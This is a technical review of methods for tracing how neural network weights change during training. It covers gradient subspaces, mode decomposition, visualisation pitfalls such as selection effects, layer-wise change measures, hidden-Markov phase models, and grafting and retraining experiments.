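Song and colleagues reproduced their main results with only two weights, x and y, and the loss

loss = ½ · (1000x² + y²)

This is a valley with steep sides along x and a floor that slopes gently along y. To imitate minibatches, each step uses the loss with 100xy either added or subtracted at random. At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the true gradient is 10 along x and 0.5 along y, so it points almost entirely along x. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the next step takes x to either 0.004 or 0.014. On average, this movement along the direction that dominates the gradient raises the x term of the loss from 0.050 to 0.053.

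Over a longer run, different measures of change rank the two weights differently. If both start at 1, x reaches the bottom of the valley within about 50 steps and then jitters around it. A typical step moves x by about 0.01y, 100 times the steady decline in y. But after 10,000 steps x is still close to zero, while y has fallen to about 0.37. Measured from step 100 onwards, x therefore travels a much longer path than y, even though y has a much larger net change. A first-order estimate of loss credit, which ignores curvature, would give x about 500 times as much credit as y.

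*Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed the general case for quadratic losses with very many weights. It proved that if the steep directions are steep enough compared with the others, there is a range of learning rates at which dominant updates raise the expected loss while bulk updates lower it. At the point in the two-weight example, this range is about 0.00008 to 0.4. The theory explains the experiments well, although a real network's loss is not quadratic.

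*Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports a similar result for training in which several workers train separately and regularly average their changes. Keeping only the dominant part of the averaged change made the loss stall or diverge, while keeping only the bulk part matched normal training and was sometimes slightly faster.

The steep directions still help keep training stable. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) used Bulk-SGD from the first step and often matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SGD, but at larger learning rates the loss frequently diverged early in training. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* argues that movement in the dominant subspace explains changes in the steepness of the loss better than it explains the fall in the loss itself.

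Song and colleagues showed that learning happens in the bulk, which contains every direction except the two or ten steepest, but not that it needs many of those directions. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) sorted directions by how a small change in a network's starting weights alters its final weights. Confining training to about 750 directions in which such changes grow, or about 1,000 in which they shrink, did little harm to the final test loss. Confining it to the remaining directions prevented any progress. The paper also calls these remaining directions the bulk, but they are not the bulk of the Hessian. So learning can succeed in a small subspace, though not in the one that contains most of the gradient.

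### Movement that the loss cannot detect

Some directions have no effect on the loss at all. A small recurrent network, which feeds its state back into itself at every time step, makes this easy to see. Suppose that it has 100 neurons with state h, a single input x and the update rule

h(new) = m · (n · h) + b · x

where m, n and b are lists of 100 weights, and n · h multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The connections between neurons have rank 1, because everything that the network carries from one step to the next passes through the single number n · h. The output is c · h, where c is another list of 100 weights, and the state starts at zero.

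The output depends on the weights only through four numbers: n · m, n · b, c · m and c · b. If training adjusts only m and n, it can change only the first three. At any moment, then, at most three independent directions in the space of the 200 trainable weights affect the loss to first order. These directions are loss-visible, and the remaining directions, at least 197 of them, are loss-invisible. Plain SGD never steps along the invisible directions, because every minibatch gradient is a combination of the visible ones. Weight decay and Adam's rescaling of each weight can move the weights along the invisible directions, sometimes a long way.

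This movement can still matter. Suppose that the network later receives a second input through a new list of weights, d. Its response will depend on n · d, which may have changed a great deal without affecting the loss on the original task. A direction is loss-invisible only for particular inputs and a particular loss. Nonlinear networks don't divide as neatly into loss-visible and loss-invisible directions, but the same caution applies to them.

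### Mode Dynamics

Measuring how each direction affects the network's output avoids relying on distance or loss alone. *Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026) does this for entire training runs. The method arranges the updates, which are the changes in all the weights from each checkpoint to the next, as the columns of a table. It then applies SVD to the table to get a set of directions called modes. Every update is an exact sum of these modes, each multiplied by an amplitude that changes from one checkpoint to the next.

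Analysing updates instead of weights avoids the random-walk problem. In a large network, fifty independent random updates of equal length would be almost at right angles to one another, so each mode would hold about 2% of the movement. Updates of unequal length can still concentrate some of the movement in fewer modes, and they arise when the learning rate changes or the checkpoints are unevenly spaced.

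The next stage calculates how fast the output changes as the weights move along each mode, and multiplies this rate by the mode's amplitude. Suppose a model's output is 10p + q, where p and q are positions along two modes. Moving 0.1 along p changes the output by 1, and moving 0.5 along q changes it by 0.5. The q mode has 25 times as much squared movement but half the effect on the output. In a neural network, these rates change during training, so the method recalculates them along the recorded path.

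Honarvar then tests whether a few modes can reconstruct what the network learned. The test adds the chosen modes' contributions over the whole run to the untrained network's output, then compares the result with the trained network's output. In small networks that learned to reproduce a sine curve, ten modes were almost enough, with an average R² of 0.998 after 20,000 epochs. Random directions did poorly, as did a version that kept using the rates from the start of training.

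The largest test used Pythia-70M, whose 51 public checkpoints give 50 modes. Honarvar ranked the modes by their effect on the model's next-token scores on one set of texts and tested them on another. The table compares this ranking with one based on squared movement. R² measures how well the chosen modes reconstruct the change in scores, and agreement is how often the reconstruction and the trained model have the same top token.

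| Modes kept | R², ranked by output | R², ranked by movement | Agreement, ranked by output | Agreement, ranked by movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.451 | 0.121 | 0% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 0.728 | 0.134 | 0% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 0.858 | 0.741 | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 0.967 | 0.945 | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 | 77.3% | 77.3% |

The five modes that moved most reconstructed very little of the change in scores, while the five with the largest effects reconstructed most of it. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that the modes that move most are not necessarily the ones that change the output most. The two rankings were still similar, with a rank correlation of 0.88, and with 20 modes the choice of ranking made little difference. Output change was also concentrated in fewer modes than movement. The participation ratio, an effective number of modes calculated as one divided by the sum of the squared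 shares, was 5.1 for output change and 16.7 for movement.

The last two columns show that a few modes can describe the broad change in the scores without reproducing the model's predictions. With 20 modes, R² was 0.967, but the reconstruction never had the same top token as the trained model. R² adds up errors over all 50,304 possible tokens, whereas a prediction depends only on which token scores highest. The full set of modes matched the trained model's top token in 77.3% of cases. The remaining mismatch was mostly due to coarse numerical integration, since a finer calculation using the complete updates reached 97.7%. With twice as many checkpoints and finer integration, 80 of the 100 available modes gave 64.1% agreement.

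Results were similarly mixed for an autoencoder, a network that here compresses images and then restores them. The 50 modes that moved most contained only 44% of the squared movement but reconstructed the change in output with an R² of 0.912. To test whether the pattern of movement mattered, Honarvar shuffled the movements among the weights within each layer's tensors and randomly flipped their signs. The average R² fell to −0.909, worse than predicting a constant. The sizes of the movements alone could not have produced the learned output, as the 100-by-100 matrix also shows on a small scale.

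Honarvar also intervened while training a small transformer to perform induction, which here means finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeating what came after it. After an ordinary run, Honarvar restarted from the same initial weights and removed the part of every gradient along that run's leading modes. Removing the leading mode lowered average accuracy on new sequences after 7,000 steps from 95.7% to 29.8%, and removing the leading three lowered it to 21.5%. Removing modes with similar amounts of movement but smaller effects left accuracy at 86% to 89%. Removing shuffled versions of the leading modes made almost no difference.

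This suggests that the modes do more than summarise the trajectory. However, the test covered only one task and five runs of a model with about 13,000 weights. Training also stopped after 10,000 steps, so the impaired networks might have recovered in some other way if it had continued. Removing five modes did less damage than removing three, leaving accuracy at 38.6%.

The modes depend on how far apart the recorded checkpoints are. On a similar induction task, Honarvar compared the five leading modes from checkpoints 100 steps apart with those from checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. The two sets overlapped by only 53%, although a few modes described most of the output change in both cases. The claim that a few modes were enough is therefore safer than the claim that any particular mode is a lasting part of the network. Honarvar's method also does not identify the components or circuits behind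 a mode.

### Rank-1 updates in reinforcement learning

According to a rank-1 account of reinforcement learning proposed in 2025, most of what a model gains comes from a single direction in each weight matrix. This is compatible with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that reinforcement-learning updates have nearly full rank, because rank counts every non-zero singular value, however small, and a little random noise is enough to give any matrix full rank.

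A useful direction could be hard to find by looking at single weights. Suppose, for example, that noise moves each weight in a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix by about 1 unit, and that learning adds a rank-1 pattern that moves each weight by 0.1 units. The pattern contributes only about 1% of the squared movement and hardly affects which weights moved furthest. But its singular value is 100, while the largest singular value of the noise is about 63, so the pattern stands out clearly in the combined matrix, where the largest singular value is about 110.

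The example shows only that a rank-1 account is possible. A large singular value can also come from a few rows that moved unusually far, or from weight decay, which shrinks every weight in proportion to its size. The deciding test is whether the model keeps its new performance when only the leading term of each weight difference remains. Even if it does, the change need not be confined to a few weights, because a rank-1 pattern can move every weight in the matrix.

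### When to use single weights and when to use directions

Tracking single weights works better than following directions when the question is about individual stored values, such as which weights to prune, which to send when updating a copy of the model, or whether the number format's limited precision has hidden small changes. It also works better for weights with an identifiable role, such as the embedding entries for one token. It is useful for a first look at a training run because it doesn't assume that the same pattern persists over time.

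Directions work better than single weights when many small changes may add up, as they usually do in large weight matrices. When Kangaslahti and colleagues looked for the skill of carrying a digit in addition, directions isolated it much more cleanly than single weights. Directions also suit questions about output better, since a neuron's output depends on a weighted sum of its inputs and not on any one weight alone.

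A shuffle test can help show whether single weights or directions better describe how a matrix changed. The researcher randomly rearranges the entries of the weight difference, calculates the largest singular value, and repeats this many times. If the original difference has a much larger value than the shuffled ones, the weights moved in a pattern that a list of single weights would miss. If the values are similar but a few entries are far larger than the rest, single weights describe the change well. If the values are similar and no entries stand out, the change is spread widely with no strong pattern, and a short list of weights or directions will probably leave out most of it.

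## Drawing the weights over the course of training

A plot over time can show when and how weights moved, which a ranking of weights or directions leaves out. But every plot omits most of the network, and how a researcher chooses what to draw can create patterns that look like learning.

### Lines for a few weights

The most detailed plot has training steps on the horizontal axis and one line per weight, showing either its value or its change since the start of training. Plotting the change is usually better, because weights of different sizes can then share a scale. The lines show whether a weight drifted steadily, jumped once or swung back and forth. The plot becomes hard to read with more than about twenty lines. A dot at each checkpoint shows when the weights were recorded, since the lines may miss movement in between.

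*In situ TensorView* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a tool that draws a network while it trains. Chen and colleagues picked three weights arbitrarily from a small digit classifier and used their values as coordinates in space, with colour for time. They drew four paths, each covering 44,000 steps. All four began with a fairly straight stretch of 100 to 200 steps and then wandered. Chen and colleagues suggested that the network had quickly come close to a local minimum, a point where any small change raises the loss. One path looked like a staircase, which they read as a jump from the area around one minimum to another. The paths cannot confirm either interpretation, because they include neither the loss nor the other weights. They were more useful for spotting a fault. When the learning rate was 0.05 instead of 0.001, the path was almost straight and the network stopped learning.

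### The selection effect

If a researcher draws the 1% of weights with the largest net change, the lines will fan out from zero and appear to have been heading for their final values all along. This happens even if every weight moves at random.

Let x(t) be a weight's change after t of T steps, and let every step be independent noise of the same typical size. If we know that the steps add up to a final change of X, each one contributed X/T on average, because nothing distinguishes one step from another. So

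average of x(t), given X = X · t/T

The average path is a straight line from the start to the final value, and individual weights scatter around it, but not very widely. If the typical final change is 1, the 1% of weights that change most end up having changed by about 2.9 on average. Halfway through training, they have changed by about 1.45, give or take 0.5.

| Point in the run | Top 1% already on their final side of zero | Randomly chosen weights already on their final side |
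|---|---|---|
| One quarter | about 95% | 67% |
| Halfway | over 99% | 75% |

PCA plots have a related weakness, since random walks produce smooth curves there too.

To avoid this problem, the researcher can choose the weights using one set of checkpoints and plot them over another. For example, the researcher can rank the weights by their movement in the first half of training and draw only the second half. The average line will be flat if the movement was random, whereas a line that continues in the same direction shows that the movement was persistent. Leaving a few checkpoints between the two periods helps with weights that swing around a fixed value. These weights are likely to be selected when they are far from that value, and without a gap they will seem to reverse as soon as the plot begins.

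Another option is to choose the weights from one run and plot them in a second run that starts from the same weights but uses the data in a different order. If a weight fell in the first run, its line in the second should be flipped, so that a weight that moves in the same direction in both runs always appears as a rise.

A plot of the weights that change most should also include an equal number of randomly chosen weights from the same matrices, on the same vertical scale. The random weights should have similar starting values to the selected ones, so that weight decay affects both groups alike. If the selected weights still move further and more steadily than the random ones, selection alone doesn't explain the pattern, though something other than learning could still have caused it.

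### Heat maps and maps of location

A heat map can show a few hundred weights at once. Each row is a weight, each column is a checkpoint, and the colour shows how much the weight has changed since the start of training, for instance red for a rise and blue for a fall. If many weights move at the same time, a vertical boundary appears. The same boundary can also appear where the learning rate changes or the checkpoints become further apart.

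Sorting the rows of a heat map by net change produces a neat gradient from red to blue even if the movement is pure noise, because of the same selection effect. Sorting by movement in the first half of the run avoids this for the second half of the map. In large heat maps where each row of pixels shows the average of 1,000 weights, independent movements largely cancel, and the colours become about 32 times weaker. Averaging the absolute values of the changes prevents this. A few extreme weights can also stretch the colour scale so far that the rest of the map looks pale, so it is often worth capping the scale and stating the cap.

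Chen and colleagues' tool includes an animated version, which arranges a layer's weights in a grid and updates their colours during training. They reported that blue squares always became darker blue and red squares darker red between the start of training and the state after eight epochs, which would mean that every weight moved away from zero. This would be easy to check by counting the weights that moved away from zero and comparing the count with the roughly half expected if the movement has no preferred direction.

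A location map plots the most-changed weights by their position in the network. For a language model, the rows might be layers and the columns types of matrix, with colour showing the share of each matrix's weights that are among the most-changed 1% in the network. For a single matrix, the axes can be its input and output neurons, with a dot for each most-changed weight. Such a map shows which parts of the network changed most, but not when they changed or whether the changes mattered.

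The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so a cluster of dots in a matrix usually means nothing, and reordering the neurons would scatter it. A stripe along a whole row or column, like those Zhu and colleagues found in attention matrices, can be meaningful because each row or column contains all the weights into or out of one neuron, and reordering keeps them together. But some rows will contain more dots than others by chance. If 1% of the weights in a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix are marked at random, a row has ten dots on average, but the fullest row typically has around 20.

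### Paths of whole neurons

A neuron's incoming weights form a list of numbers, so at any moment the neuron is a point in a space with one dimension per input. In *Topology of Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Gabella (2019) followed these points while small networks trained on MNIST. The simplest network had 100 hidden neurons and ten output neurons, one for each digit, and all of its weights started at zero.

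Gabella drew the paths with Mapper, an algorithm that turns a cloud of points into a graph. It divides the points from all recorded steps into overlapping bands, here by distance from zero, and groups nearby points within each band. Each group becomes a node, and a line connects two nodes if their groups share points.

The paths of the ten output neurons formed a tree. At first, all ten moved along a single trunk. The trunk then split in two, and accuracy began to rise steeply. More splits followed until there were ten branches, one for each digit. The timing of the splits matched the network's errors. The network mostly mistook nines for sevens until the branches for those digits separated. This timing is more informative than the number of branches, because each output neuron learns to detect a different digit and so must eventually separate from the others.

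After 50 epochs, the 100 hidden neurons lay on only 12 branches, and Gabella suggests that this number indicates the layer's effective capacity. One reason to doubt this is that hidden neurons that start with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients, so in exact arithmetic they would never separate. A tiny difference, such as one from rounding error, must have started the splits. Gabella also notes that longer training could produce more branches.

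The shape of the graph also depends on choices made when drawing it. When a network with two hidden layers started from tiny random weights, the neurons of its first hidden layer moved along what looked like a smooth surface. The Mapper graph of these points was a tree when Gabella divided them by distance from zero, and a dense grid when he divided them by their first three principal components.

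Shapes like these may not add anything to simpler measurements. Gogulapati (2026), in *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision*, trained 15 networks to classify small pictures of clothing: five with correct labels, five with randomly shuffled labels, and five with labels reshuffled every epoch. Gogulapati measured how strongly the neurons' weight vectors formed loops. In all five sets of runs, this measure, averaged over the run, was higher in one middle layer with correct labels than with either kind of random labels.

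But predicting the type of label from the first five epochs was harder. On runs it had not been trained on, the classifier was right 60.0% of the time using topological measures, 66.7% using ordinary measures such as the loss and the size of the weights, and 60.0% using both. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The difference between 60.0% and 66.7% is one network out of 15, too small to show that ordinary measures are better. Still, the results show that a clear separation in a plot of the full run need not help with prediction.

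### Change per layer

Drawing one curve per layer covers the whole network with far fewer lines. Agrawal, Tendle and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Layer-Wise Weight Change*, used this measure:

relative weight change = (sum of |w(t) − w(t−1)| over the layer) / (sum of |w(t−1)| over the layer)

Here t counts epochs. If a layer's three weights go from 0.2, −0.1 and 0.7 to 0.25, −0.1 and 0.65, the result is 0.10/1.0, or 10%. Because the formula adds up the absolute values of the weights before dividing, a single weight near zero cannot produce a huge value. But a value of 1% can mean that every weight changed by 1%, or that a few changed a lot and the rest not at all.

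Agrawal and colleagues trained three image classifiers on four datasets for 150 epochs, with five random seeds each and a constant learning rate within each run. They concluded that later layers generally change more than earlier ones. The table shows which part of each network had the highest relative change.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (four blocks) | Blocks 3 and 4, about equal | Block 4 | Block 3 | Block 3 |
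| VGG-19 | Middle layers | Middle and later layers | Middle layers | Middle layers |
| AlexNet | Middle layers | Later layers | Later layers | Later layers |

The exceptions are substantial. In VGG-19, the later layers changed least on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that deep networks don't need the full capacity of their last layers for easy tasks but use more of it for hard ones, such as CIFAR-100 with its 100 classes. This explanation fits ResNet-18 and VGG-19 reasonably well, but AlexNet changed most in its later layers even on MNIST, the easiest task, which they attribute to AlexNet being shallower. AlexNet's learning rate also varied from 0.001 on CIFAR-10 to 0.1 on MNIST, so differences between its curves can't be attributed to the task alone.

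Some of the difference between layers could come from the denominator of the relative change. The last block of ResNet-18 has eight times as many channels as the first, and common initialisation schemes give smaller starting weights to neurons with more inputs. The weights in the last block would start about √8 (2.8) times smaller, so moving them the same distance would give a relative change about 2.8 times as large.

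Agrawal and colleagues also assume that a layer is approaching its optimum when its curve stays low. But minibatch noise can keep the curve high after the layer has stopped learning, and a falling learning rate lowers the curve whether or not the layer has finished learning.

For networks with a hundred layers or more, even one curve per layer is too many. Agrawal, Tendle and colleagues (2021), in *WeightScale*, therefore grouped layers with similar curves:

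1. Put the curves in a table, with one row per layer and one column per epoch.
2. Replace outlying values with the mean.
3. Compress the table to two dimensions with PCA and use a scree plot, which here shows how the fit improves as clusters are added, to choose the number of clusters.
4. Group the layers with K-means, which looks for clusters whose members are close to their average.
5. Draw all the curves, with one colour per cluster.

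This reduced each network to between two and five clusters. In ResNet-50, later layers changed less than earlier ones on CIFAR-10 and more on CIFAR-100, which again suggested an effect of task difficulty. The results for EfficientNet-B4 are weaker evidence because the paper shows the layer types judged most interesting, and so compares one type on CIFAR-10 with another on CIFAR-100.

K-means returns the requested number of clusters even when the layers vary smoothly, so the colours alone do not show that distinct groups exist. It also tends to group curves by their height, so a researcher interested in when layers change would do better to rescale every curve to the same average first. Replacing outliers is also risky, because a short burst of change may be what the researcher is looking for. Several layers with large spikes formed their own clusters, and Agrawal and colleagues could not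 tell whether these spikes were noise.

### Dividing a run into phases

The least detailed picture reduces each checkpoint to a single label. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of a process that moves between a few unobserved states. They calculated 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, including their average size, their variance and the spread of each matrix's singular values. They then rescaled each statistic to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

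The model assumes that each state has its own typical values of these statistics, with Gaussian variation around them, and a fixed probability of moving to each of the other states. Fitting the model to many runs gives the states, the transition probabilities and a state label for every checkpoint. Hu and colleagues chose the number of states using a score that rewards a good fit to held-out runs and penalises complexity. A plot can show the states as coloured bands along the time axis, or a diagram can show each state as a circle and each observed transition as an arrow.

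The 2025 ICLR Blogposts tutorial *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* applied the method to a small transformer learning addition modulo 113. Without access to the loss, the method divided the run into three phases that roughly matched memorisation, generalisation and convergence. The change in behaviour was therefore detectable from simple weight statistics.

Hu and colleagues trained 40 networks on the same task with different seeds and found that they took different routes through the diagram. The fastest route went straight from the first state to the one in which the networks generalised. Typical weight size fell by 1.68 standard deviations on the way, while slower routes began with a fall of 0.59 or 2.08. They call a state a detour if some runs skip it and the runs that visit it tend to converge more slowly. Adding layer normalisation and using smaller batches removed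 the detours, and the networks converged about 30 times faster.

The share of time that a run spent in each state accounted for 97.7% of the variation in convergence time. A close relationship is unsurprising, because a run that takes longer to generalise will spend longer in the states before generalisation. Hu and colleagues make clear that they were not forecasting.

A hidden Markov model will also divide a smooth process into phases. When Hu and colleagues trained 40 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, learning was smooth and every run passed through the same states in the same order. The weights simply grew at each transition. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) found something similar in language models when they fitted five states to ten runs at each of five model sizes. At the smallest size, the transitions came after about 5,000, 38,000, 72,000 and 108,000 of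 the 143,000 steps. The last four phases were nearly equal in length, as one would expect if the hidden Markov model were dividing up a gradual change. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), which uses the same 14 statistics and also settles on five states, treats this number only as a setting for how coarsely to divide training.

The diagrams in *PolyPythias* were better at identifying unusual runs. Only two of the 50 runs departed from the normal sequence of states. Both had sudden loss spikes, and both departed long before their test scores fell. Even so, van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 steps of training to predict final performance reliably from the states. The prediction was close only for the largest model size. Two of the ten runs at that size were the failures, so the prediction may have done little more than separate them from the rest.

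To check whether phases are real, a researcher can fit the same model to a smooth curve drawn through each statistic, with similar noise added. If this produces similar boundaries, the original ones are not evidence of distinct phases. An even better check is to test whether networks perform differently across a boundary. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) fits a hidden Markov model to compressed weights from classifiers trained separately on successive periods of data, and reports that the classifiers generalise better to other periods in the same state than to periods across a boundary.

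### Interactive tools

Two tools from 2026 let users watch the weights change live. *NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026) presents a web page that trains small feedforward networks on simple tables of data, such as flower measurements. It draws neurons as circles and weights as labelled lines, which can be thicker for larger weights. Green pulses travel forward through the network as it calculates its output, and red pulses carry the error back. Each weight changes only when the red pulse reaches its neuron, so the user can compare the weight's values before and after an update.

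Sharma and Rawassizadeh compared NeuroViz with six existing tools in a study of 31 graduate students in computer science and data science who already knew the basics of neural networks. Every participant used all seven tools in random order, for about five to seven minutes each and without set tasks, then filled in a questionnaire. NeuroViz had the highest average usability score, 81.0 out of 100. TensorFlow Playground, an older tool for experimenting with small networks, came second with 77.8, and the other five scored between 59.8 and 67.2.

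NeuroViz did not differ significantly from TensorFlow Playground in usability, mental workload or trust. When asked which tool was most effective, 12 participants named TensorFlow Playground and 10 named NeuroViz. NeuroViz did significantly better on usability than four of the other five tools. The paper reports no significant difference from the fifth, CNN Explainer, but its test is stricter than necessary because it corrects for multiple comparisons twice, by raising the p-values and lowering the significance threshold. With one correction, this difference is also significant.

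Of the 26 participants who gave a clear answer, 19 said the tools had changed how transparent they considered neural networks. But the study did not test whether anyone understood training better, and users can find an animation clear and convincing yet draw the wrong conclusion from it. A stronger study would ask participants to predict something, such as how an update would change if the learning rate doubled, and score their answers. It could also show some of them an animation with the weight changes shuffled, to see whether they felt they understood it just as well.

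*WeightScope* (Gerg, 2026) handles much larger networks, drawing every weight in one live image even for a model with 20 million weights. It arranges the weights along a Hilbert curve, a line that folds back and forth to fill a square, which keeps weights stored near each other close together on the screen. The user can switch between the weights' values, the sizes of their changes and the sizes of their gradients. On a two-million-pixel display, each pixel represents about ten of the 20 million weights. A bright patch may therefore contain weights that barely changed, and its shape partly reflects the arbitrary order of the neurons.

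WeightScope also lets the user paint over a region during training and either freeze its weights or set them to zero. In Gerg's demonstration, a ResNet-18 trains on CIFAR-100 while the user freezes part of the early layers, then temporarily zeroes a region in the middle of the network and watches how the loss changes. This goes further than other live displays because the user can see whether the network depends on a region. But zeroing a bright patch removes more than its recent changes, as zeroing did in Eichin and colleagues' experiment. Zeroing a dim patch with the same number of weights in the same layer would give some idea of whether a rise in the loss was related to brightness.

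## Testing whether the chosen weights carry what was learned

A ranking, a direction or a plot can suggest which weights matter, but testing the suggestion requires changing some of the network's weights and measuring how much of the learned performance remains.

### Four experiments

Each experiment needs a list of chosen weights, such as the 1% that changed most, and copies of the network saved before and after training.

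1. Give the chosen weights their trained values and return all the others to their starting values. If the network still performs well, the changes in the chosen weights are sufficient.
2. Do the reverse, returning the chosen weights to their starting values and leaving the others as trained. If performance drops, the trained network needs those changes.
3. Go back to the starting weights and train again with only the chosen weights free to move. If this works, changing these weights is enough to learn the task, though ordinary training may have learned it in another way.
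4. Set the chosen weights of the trained network to zero. If performance drops, the network uses those weights, but it may be using what they held before training.

Let m be 1 for a chosen weight and 0 for any other. The first two experiments then use these weights:

keep the chosen changes: w = w(0) + m · (w(T) − w(0))

undo the chosen changes: w = w(T) − m · (w(T) − w(0))

A set of changes can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose that two weights, u and v, both go from 0 to 1, and that the network answers correctly only when uv is at least 0.5. Undoing either change leaves only the other, and the network then answers incorrectly, so each change is necessary but not sufficient. If the network instead answers correctly whenever u + v is at least 0.5, either change is sufficient by itself, so neither is necessary.

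The fourth experiment, which zeroes the weights, changes them much more than the second, which resets them to their values before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, resetting it changes it by 0.02, while zeroing it changes it by 0.52. Most of the damage from zeroing could therefore come from losing the 0.50 that was there before fine-tuning.

The score also needs a baseline. If training raises accuracy from 50% to 90% and the altered network reaches 86%, it has kept 96% of the accuracy but only 90% of the gain:

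share of gain kept = (altered score − starting score) / (trained score − starting score)

### Grafting

In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) ran the first experiment, which they called model grafting. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language model, on 13 tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. They then copied the fine-tuned values of a few weights into the pretrained model.

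To choose the weights, they began with the most-changed 0.001% and let an optimiser revise the list. Each weight has an adjustable number S, which the sigmoid function σ converts to a value between 0 and 1. If b is 1 for weights on the original list and 0 for the others, the revised mask is

m = b · (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − b) · σ(S)

When σ(S) for a weight is near 0, the weight stays on or off the list as before. When it is near 1, the weight is added if it was off the list and removed if it was on it. All the σ(S) values start near 0, and 100 steps of gradient descent adjust them to lower the grafted model's loss on the task. The weights themselves do not change during this search.

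The final lists contained at most 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500. With 4,096 training examples per class, the grafted models reached at least 95% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy on every task. The table compares them with grafts of the same size that used random weights or the weights with the highest Fisher information in the pretrained model. The last column uses the random graft's score as the starting score, since changing a random 0.01% of the weights should barely affect the model.

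| Task | Random graft | Fisher graft | Learned graft | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain kept by learned graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews (SST-2) | 77.8 | 90.8 | 92.4 | 92.3 | 101% |
| News topics (AG News) | 65.8 | 80.3 | 91.1 | 92.7 | 94% |
| Question answered by a text (QNLI) | 50.7 | 65.1 | 84.7 | 88.0 | 91% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 51.6 | 57.0 | 76.3 | 79.6 | 88% |

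Taking the most-changed weights worked much less well than the learned selection, especially for very small sets. Panigrahi and colleagues concluded that the most-changed weights neither describe the skill concisely nor relate closely to the task. These weights were still a useful starting point, because many of them remained in the final selection.

When the selection is learned, good performance may come from the search over millions of weights rather than from what the network learned in fine-tuning. Choosing 8,500 weights out of 85 million can encode about 125,000 bits of information, none of which has to come from fine-tuning. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) showed that selection alone can raise accuracy. They took an image classifier with random weights, set some of them to zero and left the rest untrained. With a good choice of which weights to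 set to zero, based on how they had changed in an earlier training run, the network classified 80% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 10% by chance.

A random graft involves no search, so it does not control for the search's effect on performance. A fairer control would shuffle the weight difference within each matrix and run the same search on the shuffled version. If the resulting graft did equally well, the search would explain the performance.

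Panigrahi and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on eight tasks at once and learned a separate list for each task. The lists barely overlapped, and each helped mainly with its own task and a few similar ones. Combining the lists for a group of tasks kept about 70% of the gains on those tasks. This result is harder to attribute to the search, because the optimiser had never tested the lists together.

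A grafted model can also match the fine-tuned model's accuracy but behave differently. On tasks with pairs of sentences, the two models made the same prediction on only 88.9% of test examples. The grafted model was also much less overconfident. Its average calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 3.6 points, compared with 13.2 for the fine-tuned model.

Whether a small graft exists depends partly on how the model was trained, including the choice of optimiser. The main results used SGD, but many other language models are trained with AdamW. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, they found no sparse graft that performed well on either of the two tasks they tested. They found sparse grafts again after adding a penalty on the total movement of the weights. This fits Adam's tendency to spread movement more evenly across weights, though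 the model trained on eight tasks with AdamW had sparse grafts without a penalty.

### Retraining only the chosen weights

Panigrahi and colleagues also ran the third experiment, retraining the grafted weights from their pretrained values. On the question-answering task, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 87.4%, almost as high as with full fine-tuning. But the same weights had apparently learned a different solution, because on SNLI, a different set of sentence pairs, the retrained model scored 66.4% and the original graft 80.1%.

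The difference is even clearer for biases, the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums. Training only the biases, about 0.1% of the model, gave 87.8% on the question-answering task, compared with 88.0% for training everything. But when Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned a model in the ordinary way and then kept only the changes in its biases, it performed poorly. This shows that ordinary fine-tuning does not store the skill in the biases, even though the model can learn the task by training them alone.

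*Full Deep Neural Network Training on a Pruned Weight Budget* (Golub, Lemieux and Lis, 2019) used retraining of this kind to save memory. Its method, DropBack, trains only a fixed number of weights, those with the largest accumulated gradients. Under plain SGD, this is close to choosing the weights with the largest net change. At each step, an untrained weight can replace a trained one if its current gradient is large enough, and the replaced weight returns to its starting value. The program regenerates starting values from a random seed instead of storing them.

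On ImageNet, an 11-million-weight ResNet-18 had an error rate of 31.59% when all its weights were trained. With 2 million trained weights the error was 29.95%, and with 1 million it was 32.01%, which Golub and colleagues describe as no loss of accuracy. With half a million, too few to maintain accuracy, it rose to 39.53%. These results show that a network can learn well when only a small fraction of its weights are trained. They are weak evidence that the weights with the largest gradients are the right ones to train, because Golub and colleagues did not compare them with randomly chosen weights.

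In *Composable Sparse Fine-Tuning for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Ansell, Ponti and colleagues (2021) tested net change more directly. They fine-tuned all the weights of a multilingual language model, ranked them by absolute net change, and reset them to their pretrained values. Then they fine-tuned again, training only the top-ranked weights. To adapt the model to a new language, they trained 7.6 million weights, which was 4.3% of one model and 2.8% of another. They did the same for tasks such as finding names in text, then added the language and task changes together. The combined changes let the model do the task in a language for which it had seen no labelled examples.

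Fine-tuning the most-changed weights beat adapters, which are small extra layers added to the model, by a large margin across 35 languages. But this compares two ways of fine-tuning, so it does not show that the most-changed weights were a better choice than others. To test that, Ansell and colleagues also fine-tuned randomly chosen weights on two of their four tasks.

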